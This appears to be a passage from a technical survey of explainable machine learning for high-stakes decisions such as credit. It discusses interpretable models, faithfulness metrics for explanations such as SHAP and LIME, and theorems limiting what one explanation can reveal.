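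The framework's best idea is probably to break the score down by type of decision. The overall debt was 0.23 on the day regulators came to audit the system, but Pathak reports 0.62 for transactions above $10,000, the ones customers are most likely to contest. An average alone would have hidden the higher figure.

The case study's numbers are hard to reconcile, however. Pathak says that the system breached its limit and that a trend line could have predicted the breach six months ahead, but the score on audit day was below the limit of 0.25. The stated trend of 0.008 a week would add about 0.4 over the year, while the reported scores rose by only 0.12, from 0.11 to 0.23. Pathak is the sole author and has filed a patent application covering the framework, so an independent test would be very useful.

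### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin would avoid most of this by using a model that people can read, at least for high-stakes decisions. Rudin thinks there can be no all-purpose definition of interpretability, because what counts as readable depends on the field. That is a reason to doubt that one score could work for every model.

The central argument is that an explanation of a black box can't be faithful to it everywhere, because if it were, the lender could use the explanation instead. A surrogate that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, for example, misdescribes it on the other 10%. The reader usually can't tell where an explanation is wrong.

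Rudin adds that a surrogate may use different features from the original model even when their outputs agree closely. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, and if COMPAS uses those in a non-linear way, a linear model fitted to its scores can give weight to race even if COMPAS doesn't.

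The argument that explanations must be wrong is strong against surrogates presented as substitutes for the whole model, but weaker against partial statements. "You would have got the loan with £45,000" leaves out nearly everything about the model and can still be exactly true. Rudin has a different objection to counterfactuals, which is that the smallest change isn't the same for everyone, since one applicant can easily reduce their debt by $1,000 and another can't. This limits how useful a counterfactual is but doesn't make it false.

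Rudin also raises more practical problems with COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, and a complicated score makes the errors hard to notice. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge who could read the model would see this immediately.

As an alternative, Rudin presents a model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if any of these is true:

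- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its rates of correct and mistaken predictions are similar to those of COMPAS, which suggests that the secrecy and the 130 inputs did not make COMPAS more accurate. The comparison doesn't show that simple models match complex machine learning. As Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS without a standard learning algorithm, and it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

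Rudin's evidence on complexity comes partly from a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. Rudin has also worked in healthcare, criminal justice and finance, and reports never finding a high-stakes application in any of these fields or in energy that needed a black box, though this is only one researcher's experience.

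Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more expertise and often much more computation to build, and that companies that sell predictions would lose money if customers could copy the model onto an index card.

One policy proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The weaker proposal would be easier for auditors, who could check the reported accuracy on test data without any interpretability score. However, the organisation selling the black box would also build the alternatives, and might not try very hard to make them accurate.

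### How much accuracy is lost

The usual objection to Rudin is that simpler models make more mistakes, and mistakes in lending or medicine also hurt people. Rudin calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability, especially when they use structured data with meaningful features, such as loan applications. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* likewise describes newer interpretable credit models that appear to avoid the trade-off. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Either side could cite that figure, because the remaining gap might be trivial for one lender but expensive for another.

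Atrey and colleagues found a modest loss of accuracy in their study of product reviews. The table gives the percentage of star ratings that each model predicted correctly. Logistic regression and the neural network used the same word representation (TF-IDF). Random guessing would get 20%.

| Product category | Logistic regression | Neural network | BERT | Logistic regression with BERT's score added |
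|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell phones | 48.1 | 48.8 | 53.8 | 53.7 |
| Office products | 53.8 | 54.6 | 55.8 | 59.0 |
| Automotive | 49.9 | 48.1 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| Video games | 50.2 | 51.6 | 53.5 | 54.3 |

Logistic regression is two to six percentage points less accurate than BERT. It is about as accurate as the neural network, and more accurate in one category, so opacity alone doesn't improve accuracy much. Some of BERT's lead probably comes from its earlier training on other product reviews, while the other models had at most 10,000 reviews per category. Atrey and colleagues conclude that accuracy tends to rise as interpretability falls, but not consistently. Free text is a hard case for Rudin's argument, because single words are much less informative than the entries on a loan form.

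The far larger benchmark by Billa and colleagues compares only interpretable models, so it shows how much the choice among them matters but can't measure what a lender loses by avoiding black boxes. On the 137 datasets that involved predicting a quantity, explainable boosting machines (additive models that learn their curves from many small trees) did best, and plain linear models were near the bottom. On the 79 datasets with a yes/no outcome, as in a loan decision, explainable boosting machines had only a slight lead, and the results of most other methods overlapped.

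Shorter models lost little accuracy in these tests. LASSO did about as well as ordinary linear regression with fewer coefficients. An algorithm that searches for the smallest good decision tree came close to the accuracy of the standard one with far fewer nodes, but took roughly a hundred times as long to train. Billa and colleagues call this extra time an "interpretability tax". The best-performing model belongs to the additive family that John warns about, so its separate curves may not be the only possible account of the data, despite its accuracy.

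The reported loss in AUC from using an interpretable model can depend heavily on which interpretable models are tried. On the bond data, the random forest had an AUC of 0.99, a single decision tree 0.94, and logistic regression 0.64. Under Rudin's weaker proposal, a bank that tried only logistic regression would have reported a loss of 0.35, while a bank that also tried a tree would have reported 0.05. These figures are rough because the test set had only about ten defaults.

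## How explanations are graded for faithfulness

A validator with a LIME explanation and a SHAP explanation of the same refusal may want to know which one matches the model better. Scores for whole models don't help with this, but faithfulness metrics are meant to. Most involve changing the applicant's data in a way that should affect the output if the explanation is right, running the model again, and comparing the outputs. These metrics test only whether the explanation matches the model, so an accurate explanation of a terrible decision gets a perfect score.

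### Removing and keeping the named features

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that classify text, proposed two metrics for explanations that pick out a few words as the reasons for a decision. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's score when an analyst deletes those words. Sufficiency is the fall when the analyst deletes everything else:

$$\text{comp}(R)=s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{suff}(R)=s(x)-s(x_{R}).$$

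Here $s$ is the model's score in favour of the decision it made, $R$ is the set of named features, $x_{\setminus R}$ is the case without those features and $x_R$ is the case with only those features. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, which means the decision depended on the named features, and low sufficiency, which means those features almost produce the decision by themselves. For a feature attribution, $R$ is usually the few features with the largest attribution values. An analyst can't delete an entry from a loan form, so they replace it with reference values, as in SHAP.

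The two metrics can favour different explanations, as a credit example from Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, makes clear. A short credit history and high utilisation (having used up most of one's available credit) together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither does anything alone. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is on file. An applicant with all four problems therefore scores 9.5 above a reference applicant with none. If the refusal letter has room for two reasons, the formulas give these results for three possible letters:

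| Reasons in the letter | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| High utilisation, delinquency | 7 | 6.5 |
| Short history, high utilisation | 4 | 5.5 |

Taking out high utilisation and delinquency removes 7 points, 3 for delinquency and all 4 for the joint effect, since a short history does nothing alone. No other pair removes more. But keeping only those two leaves just the 3 points for delinquency, so the same letter scores badly on sufficiency, where delinquency and inquiries rank first.

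SHAP splits the joint effect equally, 2 points each, so a letter based on the largest Shapley values would also name delinquency and inquiries. Shanklin and colleagues point out that correcting the utilisation entry alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either entry named in that letter. Because the letter omits utilisation, the applicant would have no reason to check whether the bank had recorded it correctly.

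### Deletion curves

Both metrics depend on how many features the analyst counts as named. A deletion curve avoids that choice. The analyst removes features one at a time, starting with the one ranked highest, and averages the fall in the score over all $N$ steps. This average is the area over the perturbation curve:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[s(x)-s(x_{\setminus\{r_1,\dots,r_i\}})\bigr],$$

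where $r_1,r_2,\dots$ is the ranking. Removing features in this order gives a version of comprehensiveness, and removing them in the reverse order gives a version of sufficiency.

The result depends on the model as well as the explanation. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show this in *Normalized AOPC* with two linear models. The first gives its four features weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the case has all four, so the correct attributions are the weights. Removing the features one by one, largest weight first, lowers the model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, which averages 0.75. The second model has weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and its average is 0.90. In reverse order, where a smaller drop is better, the averages are 0.50 and 0.35. The second model looks better on both metrics, even though both explanations are exactly right. The scores differ only because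 the second model relies on fewer features.

The highest AOPC that any ranking achieves can differ widely between real language models. On one dataset, it averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that had compared models by AOPC anyway. They propose rescaling each score between the worst and best values possible for that model and case, and this can change which model ranks as most faithfully explained. Finding these values exactly requires trying every ordering of the features (40,320 orderings for eight features), so longer texts need an approximate search.

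In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) retrained a classifier for European Court of Human Rights cases, adding a training penalty intended to reduce stereotyping. Accuracy and fairness stayed the same, but the sufficiency of the classifier's SHAP explanations got worse in all five training runs. The explanations may have become less faithful, but perfectly accurate attributions would show the same decline if retraining made the model spread its reliance over more words.

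### Infidelity, surrogate fit and stability

Deletion curves use only the ranking of the features. Infidelity also uses the sizes of the numbers. It takes the change in output that the attribution $\phi$ implies for some change $I$ to the input, and compares it with the change that actually happens:

$$\text{infidelity}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

An infidelity of 0 is perfect. The analyst chooses which changes to try, and that choice can determine which explanation scores better. The earlier model $f$ gives a score of 1 only to applicants with both high debt and a missed payment. For the refused applicant, SHAP gives each factor 3/8, and LIME with a very narrow kernel gives each almost 1. If the analyst removes one factor at a time, the score falls by 1 each time, so infidelity is about 0 for LIME and 0.39 for SHAP. If the analyst removes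 both at once, the score also falls by 1, but the two LIME values add up to about 2 and the two SHAP values to 3/4. Infidelity is then about 1 for LIME and 0.06 for SHAP.

For a surrogate such as LIME's, the natural metric is how closely the surrogate $g$ follows the model on the weighted perturbed cases $z_i$:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,[f(z_i)-g(z_i)]^2}{\sum_i \pi_i\,[f(z_i)-\bar f\,]^2},$$

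where $\pi_i$ is the weight of case $i$ and $\bar f$ is the model's weighted average output. A value of 1 is a perfect fit. For the refused applicant under model $f$ this works out to $2/(2+q)$, where $q$ is the weight of a neighbour who differs in one factor. The fit rises from 0.67 with the widest kernel to almost 1 with a very narrow one. So an analyst can raise the fit simply by asking the surrogate to describe less of the model.

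Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test fit across the whole population instead. They estimate each feature's typical effect from many explanations, add up the effects, and check how well the sum reproduces the model's output on unseen cases. SHAP scored highest on real datasets, where features were related. When features were independent, it did slightly worse than partial dependence plots, which show the model's average output at each value of a feature. Interactions between features limit the score any method can reach on this test. On model $f$, no sum of separate effects can exceed an $R^2$ of 2/3, so a low score may result from the additive format rather than the particular method.

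Stability metrics measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Average sensitivity is the average change over several small random disturbances to the input, and maximum sensitivity is the largest. If the model treats nearly identical applicants alike, large differences between their explanations suggest that the explanations are unfaithful. But stability is not evidence of faithfulness, because software that gave every applicant the same list of reasons would be perfectly stable.

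### Unfamiliar inputs

Most of these metrics remove features, so, like the marginal version of SHAP, they can test the model on combinations of values that no real applicant would have. The output may then change because the combination is unusual rather than because the removed feature mattered.

Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, tried to limit this problem for models that read scanned documents such as forms and receipts. They replaced random parts of the documents with several kinds of blank and chose the kinds that reduced the model's performance least. They reasoned that every blank removes information, so any extra drop in performance probably comes from the strangeness of the input. This approach is sensible but only reduces the problem.

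*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) tested four metrics on decision trees, whose reasoning is easy to follow. The trees predicted a number that depended on how many circles, squares and crosses an image contained. For each of 2,000 test images, the explanation listed the pixels that the tree had checked. One set of images had a black background, so blacking out a pixel rarely made the image look unusual. The other set had textured backgrounds, where a black pixel is much more unusual.

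| Metric | Perfect value | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of attributions with score changes, groups of pixels | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| The same, one region at a time | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Deletion curve (AOPC) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that the metrics are not reliable enough for real use, but their results don't quite support that for every metric. As the linear models above show, an AOPC below 1 is normal even for a correct explanation. The explanations may also have been imperfect. They listed the right pixels but weighted them by how much each split had helped in training, which may not match a pixel's effect on one prediction. The fall from 0.79 to 0.30 is harder to explain away, since the explanation method stayed the same, though each background had its own tree.

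### When the metric and the method share a procedure

A metric can also give higher scores to an explanation method that works the same way it does. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and reports how much the output changes. One of the paper's metrics, the faithfulness estimate, also replaces features and correlates the output changes with the attributions, so for feature ablation it compares two sets of nearly the same measurements. Across groups of models with similar predictive performance, the average faithfulness estimate ranged from 0.79 to 0.99 for feature ablation, 0.21 to 0.57 for SHAP and −0.10 to 0.50 for LIME.

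The same three methods scored almost equally on a deletion metric, with averages that differed by at most about 0.04 within a group. A validator would therefore have little reason to prefer any of them on the deletion metric, but would clearly choose feature ablation on the faithfulness estimate. LIME was generally the most stable of the three despite its low faithfulness. Pereira and colleagues suspect that the kernel width contributed to LIME's poor results. They ran it with a narrow kernel and only 200 samples, so another setup might do better.

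Saifullah and colleagues also used the same blanks and feature groupings for the explanations and the metrics. Occlusion, which blanks out one patch of the document at a time, did best overall. This setup favors occlusion, though it may still deserve its ranking.

Even a fair test may give different explanations similar scores. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) found two methods whose rankings of database columns had a similarity of only 0.68 but whose fidelity scores were nearly the same. In the extreme case of model $f$, "high debt" alone and "missed payment" alone both have a comprehensiveness of 1, because removing either one reverses the refusal.

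### Whether the metrics agree

*XAI-Units* (2025) notes that, without a known correct attribution, metrics mostly give a rough comparison of methods and can't establish how good any of them is. Agreement between metrics would be somewhat reassuring, but the evidence for it is mixed. Sarpong and Commey summarise a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that one metric ranked highest was often the lowest on another. Similarly, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that explanations with the best result on DFFOT, a metric of the share of words an analyst must remove to flip the decision, may have the worst sufficiency.

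Saifullah and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, applying 13 explanation methods and 17 metrics to four models and eight datasets. Five faithfulness metrics, including AOPC and sufficiency, ranked the methods similarly. Two others, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with the rest. Monotonicity gave almost every explanation a zero, because a single small reversal in the curve is enough to fail, and infidelity gave most methods nearly identical values. The agreement among the five is not very surprising, since they all replace the same groups of features with the same blanks.

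Metrics for a language model's own stated reasons do worse. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two pass-or-fail tests of faithfulness gave opposite results on 36% to 54% of the explanations in one dataset, depending on the model. On average they disagreed on 48%, about as often as two coin flips would.

Researchers can test a metric without knowing the correct explanation by damaging an explanation on purpose and checking whether its score gets worse. Selbæk and Hammer tested six metrics this way. Infidelity failed to detect an explanation with shuffled values. Complexity and sparseness gave the damaged explanation a better score than the intact one. These two metrics measure how concentrated an explanation is on a few features, not how faithful it is, but toolkits report them alongside faithfulness metrics.

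Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in what an explanation claims, not from measurement error. A faithful explanation describes the model accurately, but a list of features could mean several things: that the decision depended on these features, that they were enough to produce it, or that the score would change by these amounts. A validator should therefore decide what readers will take the explanation to mean and pick the metric that tests it. This seems right for the credit letters above, where both metrics are working correctly, but infidelity's failure to detect a shuffled explanation is still a flaw in that metric.

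### The Trust Score

If metrics measure different things, combining them into one number is risky. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, do this for models that predict malnutrition levels in the regions of Madagascar. Their Trust Score is

$$T=0.5\,R+0.5\,F,\qquad F_k=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|+\epsilon}.$$

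$R$ is stability, and it equals 1 if the explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly. $F$ is the average of $F_k$ over several values of $k$. In $F_k$, $x_{\setminus k}$ is the case after the analyst replaces its top $k$ features with averages, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The fidelity formula is inverted. If replacing the top features doesn't change the output, the fraction is 0 and $F_k$ is 1, so an explanation that lists irrelevant features gets the highest possible score. The paper's text describes a value near 1 as a sign that the features matter. For the neural network, replacing LIME's top three features changed the output by about 2%, compared with about 16% for SHAP's. SHAP had found more influential features, but LIME got the higher Trust Score, 0.81 against 0.73. Using $1-F$ instead of $F$ reverses the order, with about 0.43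 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP.

Even if the formula were correct, combining stability and fidelity into one score would hide differences in each. SHAP explanations of a boosted-tree model scored 0.80, with a stability of 0.98 and a fidelity of 0.62. SHAP explanations of a more constrained neural network scored 0.81, with a stability of 0.75 and a fidelity of 0.87. A validator who cares mainly about one component would judge the two sets of explanations very differently, despite their similar scores.

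The stability score of 0.98 is odd because some of the explanations were empty. For some cases, SHAP gave every feature of the boosted-tree model a zero. The stability formula doesn't work on a list of zeros, so Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny constant to every entry, which makes all 83 features look equally important. If a slightly altered case also gets all zeros, the two lists match perfectly and stability is 1. They report this openly and treat the empty explanations as a finding, but a reader couldn't detect the problem from the score of 0.80 alone. They also say that the weights need judgement and that a single number loses nuance.

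Another approach is to use ranks. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) tests rank-based versions of faithfulness, complexity and stability on LIME, SHAP and anchors, using three credit datasets. Its rank-based faithfulness measure correlated with the conventional one at 0.72 to 0.80. Ranks solve the problem of different scales, but the top-ranked explanation can still be bad.

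### What an average hides

Nearly all the figures in this section are averages over many cases. Suppose a bank explains 1,000 decisions, and 950 of the explanations score 1 while 50 score 0. The mean is 0.95, the same as if every explanation had scored 0.95, but 50 people received a worthless explanation. If the bank refused 200 of the 1,000 applicants and all 50 failures were among them, then a quarter of the refused applicants, who had the most reason to read their explanations, got a worthless one.

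An average score can hide large differences between individual cases. In the black-background experiment of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, infidelity averaged 6 but ranged from 0 to 481 for individual images. Pereira and colleagues report an average sensitivity of 0.27 for feature ablation on one group of cases, with a largest single change of 72.6. A confidence interval for the mean doesn't show this spread, because it describes only the uncertainty in the mean. Ralinirina and colleagues, for example, give such an interval, from 0.845 to 0.851, for a Trust Score of 0.850.

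A more informative report would give the share of explanations that score below some minimum, broken down by decision and by group of applicants. Pathak's debt score, discussed earlier, has this form, though its quality formula doesn't test faithfulness. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tests faithfulness by checking whether changing the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one. This test should be easy to pass, so a failure is hard to defend. The paper reports the share of cases that pass.

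The number of cases also matters. Ralinirina and colleagues ran their audit on 30 cases. If 5% of a bank's explanations were worthless, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them about 21% of the time. An auditor would need a random sample of 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

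## What mathematical proofs say one explanation can reveal

Faithfulness metrics test whether an explanation fits the model, but even a perfect fit doesn't establish what a reader can conclude from the explanation. A loan applicant with a correct SHAP report may want to know whether paying off a debt would get them the loan. An auditor may want to know how the model treats people with similar files. Both questions concern cases outside the report, and several recent theorems limit what can be inferred about such cases from a single report.

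### Two lenders, one explanation

The lender using model $f$, from the first section, refuses only applicants with both high debt and a missed payment. Suppose another lender uses a model $h$, which gives a score of 1 to anyone with at least one of these factors and −2 to anyone with neither. Both lenders refuse applicants who score above 0.5. The factors are again independent, and each is present in half of all applicants.

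| High debt | Missed payment | Score under $f$ | Score under $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 (refuse) | 1 (refuse) |
| yes | no | 0 (accept) | 1 (refuse) |
| no | yes | 0 (accept) | 1 (refuse) |
| no | no | 0 (accept) | −2 (accept) |

For the applicant with both factors, the SHAP values under $h$ depend on four averages:

- With nothing known, the expected score is (1 + 1 + 1 − 2)/4 = 1/4.
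- With only the high debt known, it is 1, because everyone with high debt scores 1.
- With only the missed payment known, it is also 1.
- With both known, it is 1.

If high debt arrives first, it raises the expected score from 1/4 to 1 and earns 3/4. If it arrives second, the score is already 1 and it earns nothing. So

$$\phi_{\text{debt}}=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac12\cdot 0=\tfrac38,$$

and the missed payment gets 3/8 too, just as under $f$. The two lenders therefore send this applicant identical reports, with a score of 1, a starting value of 1/4 and 3/8 for each factor. If the applicant pays off the debt and applies again, the lender with model $f$ accepts and the lender with model $h$ refuses.

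The other methods do distinguish the two models. Under $h$, "high debt" is an anchor by itself, with precision 1 and coverage 1/2, and the nearest counterfactual has neither factor. LIME at its default width gives each factor about 0.58 under $f$ and about 1.25 under $h$. That difference confuses more than it helps, because someone who reads the coefficients as effects would expect paying off the debt to help more under $h$, where it doesn't help at all.

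Many more models produce the same SHAP report. Write $b$ for the score of someone with only high debt, $m$ for someone with only a missed payment, and $n$ for someone with neither. If the applicant with both scores 1, the Shapley formula gives

$$\phi_{\text{debt}}=\frac{3+b-3m-n}{8},\qquad \phi_{\text{missed}}=\frac{3+m-3b-n}{8}.$$

Both equal 3/8 exactly when $b=m$ and $n=-2b$. So any model that gives one-factor applicants some score $t$ and no-factor applicants $-2t$ meets these conditions. Model $f$ has $t=0$ and model $h$ has $t=1$.

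The report gives two equations for three unknown scores. Günther and colleagues point out that this gap widens quickly as the number of features grows, because a SHAP report on $d$ features gives $d$ equations for $2^d-1$ unknown averages. Twenty features give 20 equations for 1,048,575 unknowns.

How much the applicant learns depends on what they already know about the lender's scores:

| What the applicant already knows | Possible values of $t$ | Does paying off the debt reverse the refusal? |
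|---|---|---|
| Nothing | any number | can't tell |
| An extra risk factor never lowers the score | 0 to 1 | can't tell |
| Scores lie between −1 and 1 | −1/2 to 1/2 | yes |
| Scores lie between 0 and 1 | 0 | yes, and the model must be $f$ |

If the score is a probability, the last row applies and the report reveals the whole model. If the score is in log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, the same numbers are not enough to answer the applicant's main question.

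### A definition of "informative"

Günther and colleagues build this dependence on background knowledge into a general definition. It starts with a class $\mathcal F$ of all the models that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees. The reader then learns the model's output for the case $x_0$ and keeps only the models that give the same output. Finally the reader sees the explanation $\mathcal E$ and keeps only those that would also have produced the same explanation:

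$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},$$

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}:\mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}.$$

An explanation is non-trivial if this last step eliminates at least one model, which is a very easy test to pass. One example is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly. A decision tree's output is flat between its splits, so its gradient is almost always zero. A report of zero passes the test because it eliminates the trees that have a split exactly at the applicant's values, but the reader learns nothing from it about any other applicant.

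The definition of an informative explanation therefore looks at other cases. Draw a random sample $S$ of $n$ cases and list every pattern of outputs that the models in $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ could give them. Then make the same list for $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample for which the list gets shorter:

$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0.$$

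If the explanation is uninformative, every pattern of outputs that was possible before the reader saw it is still possible afterwards.

A perfectly faithful explanation can fail this test. For example, "Your score is 1 because the model gave you a 1" is true but adds nothing to the prediction. An explanation can also fail because the reader already knows what it would reveal. The gradient of a linear model normally reveals the entire model, but it adds nothing for a reader who already knows all the weights.

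The SHAP report that $f$ and $h$ share is informative, even for an applicant who knows nothing about the scores, because it rules out every model that treats the two kinds of one-factor applicant differently. But the applicant still can't learn from it whether to pay off the debt. Günther and colleagues call being informative necessary but "by no means sufficient" for a useful explanation, and because the requirement is so weak, it is more worrying that so many explanations fail to meet it.

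### What the theorems establish

The results depend on the type of explanation and the class of possible models. A tree's depth is the largest number of splits between its top and an endpoint, and $K$ is any fixed number.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | linear, or a function with a bounded gradient that changes at a limited rate |
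| SHAP (marginal version) | a tree of any depth | a tree of depth $K$ or less |
| Anchor, precision below 1 | a tree of any depth | a tree of depth $K$ or less |
| Anchor, precision 1 | (no such result) | a tree of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of depth $K$ or less, or a function that changes at a limited rate if the lender also reports the counterfactual's score |
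| Strong counterfactual | (no such result) | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

Perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals are informative even for very complicated models, because each guarantees the decision for a whole region of cases. The title of the 2025 version of Günther and colleagues' paper, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, is therefore a little too strong. In practice, though, software provides only weak counterfactuals.

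The proof for SHAP and deep trees shows why the negative results hold. Suppose all features are continuous, like an income recorded to unlimited precision. Someone picks a random sample of people other than the applicant and chooses any output for each of them. The task is to build a tree that gives those outputs and still produces the applicant's original score and SHAP report.

1. Every average in the Shapley formula except one holds some of the applicant's values fixed. The exception is the average over everybody. So the report depends only on that overall average and on the outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant.
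2. With continuous features, the probability that a randomly drawn person shares an exact value with the applicant is zero.
3. Start from the lender's own tree and draw a tiny box around each person in the sample, small enough to avoid every case that shares a value with the applicant. Set the output in each box as requested. A tree of unlimited depth can always add the necessary splits.
4. These changes shift the overall average slightly. Choose another region away from all the boxes and from the applicant's values, and adjust the output there until the average is back where it was.

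The new tree gives the applicant the same score and SHAP values, and it gives the sampled people any outputs requested. Such a tree can be built for any sample, so the report doesn't rule out any way the model might treat the sampled people.

Real loan files contain many yes/no entries and counts, so other applicants often share values with this one. The theorem assumes continuous data and doesn't directly cover such files. A similar construction probably works if at least one feature is continuous and the tree can split on it as finely as needed, because tiny boxes change the averages only slightly. The construction fails when there are only a few yes/no features, which is why the report on $f$ and $h$ is informative.

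An additive model is a sum of one curve per feature. Such models are supposed to be the best case for SHAP, because a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly the height of its curve at the applicant's value, minus the curve's average height. An explanation of one decision therefore covers only one point on each curve. If the income curve can jump anywhere, its height at £30,000 gives no information about its height at £45,000. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for additive models too when the curves are trees of any depth.

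SHAP can fail even for simple models when features are closely related. Günther and colleagues consider functions that are constant on each cell of a fixed grid, for which SHAP is normally informative. If two features always have the same value in the data, and the reader knows that the function averages zero, marginal SHAP becomes uninformative because it runs the model on combinations of values that never occur. The model's outputs for those combinations can be anything without changing its output for any real person.

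The positive result for shallow trees follows from a counting argument. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ endpoints. A sufficiently varied sample uses all of them, which determines the tree's average output. The SHAP report also reveals this average, because it equals the applicant's score minus the sum of the SHAP values. If the two averages conflict, the report rules out that pattern of outputs.

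An explanation can be informative by this definition and still add too little for any applicant to notice. In the proof for weak counterfactuals, a tree of depth $K$ that matches the applicant's prediction has $2^K-1$ endpoints left for everybody else, and a tree that also matches the counterfactual has $2^K-2$. At depth 20, the explanation reduces the remaining endpoints from 1,048,575 to 1,048,574.

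### Attributions and guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies yes-or-no questions such as "Would paying off the debt help?" Its theorems apply to any attribution method that is complete, meaning that its numbers add up as SHAP's do, and linear, meaning that it treats each feature separately when the model is a sum of separate terms. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference case to the case being explained.

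Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any attribution for income, and any way the output could change as income moves slightly up or down from the applicant's own, some model has both. The proof requires that the class of models include piecewise linear functions, which common neural networks can represent, and that some background cases have incomes outside that small range. For example, when income is the only feature, its SHAP value is the applicant's output minus the average output over the background cases. Changing the model outside the range can therefore produce any SHAP value without changing the model's behaviour near the applicant.

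It follows that a reader may do no better than chance. Suppose that on seeing a particular report, the reader answers "paying off the debt helps" with probability $p$. For two models that produce this report, one where it helps and one where it doesn't, the reader is right with probability $p$ on the first and $1-p$ on the second. Models $f$ and $h$ are such a pair. The two success rates always add up to 1, as they would for someone who ignored the report and flipped a coin. In the language of statistical tests, the theorem states that

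$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1,$$

where each term is the reader's lowest success rate over all models of one kind.

People also misread attributions of zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a counterexample with two yes/no features, A and B. The output is 1 whenever A is present. Without A, it is 1.5 if B is present and −0.5 if not. For a case with both, changing A alone changes the output, while changing B alone does not. But if all four combinations are equally common, SHAP gives A a value of 0 and B a value of 0.25. A's value is 0 because adding A first raises the expected output by 1/4, adding it second lowers it by 1/4, and SHAP averages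 the two.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient can correctly detect whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, while SHAP can't. This is consistent with the negative result on gradients above, which concerns larger changes. A gradient is accurate for small enough changes, but a reader who doesn't know how small they must be can't use it to predict the effect of a £5,000 repayment.

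*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear (strongly related to each other), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### Worst cases and typical models

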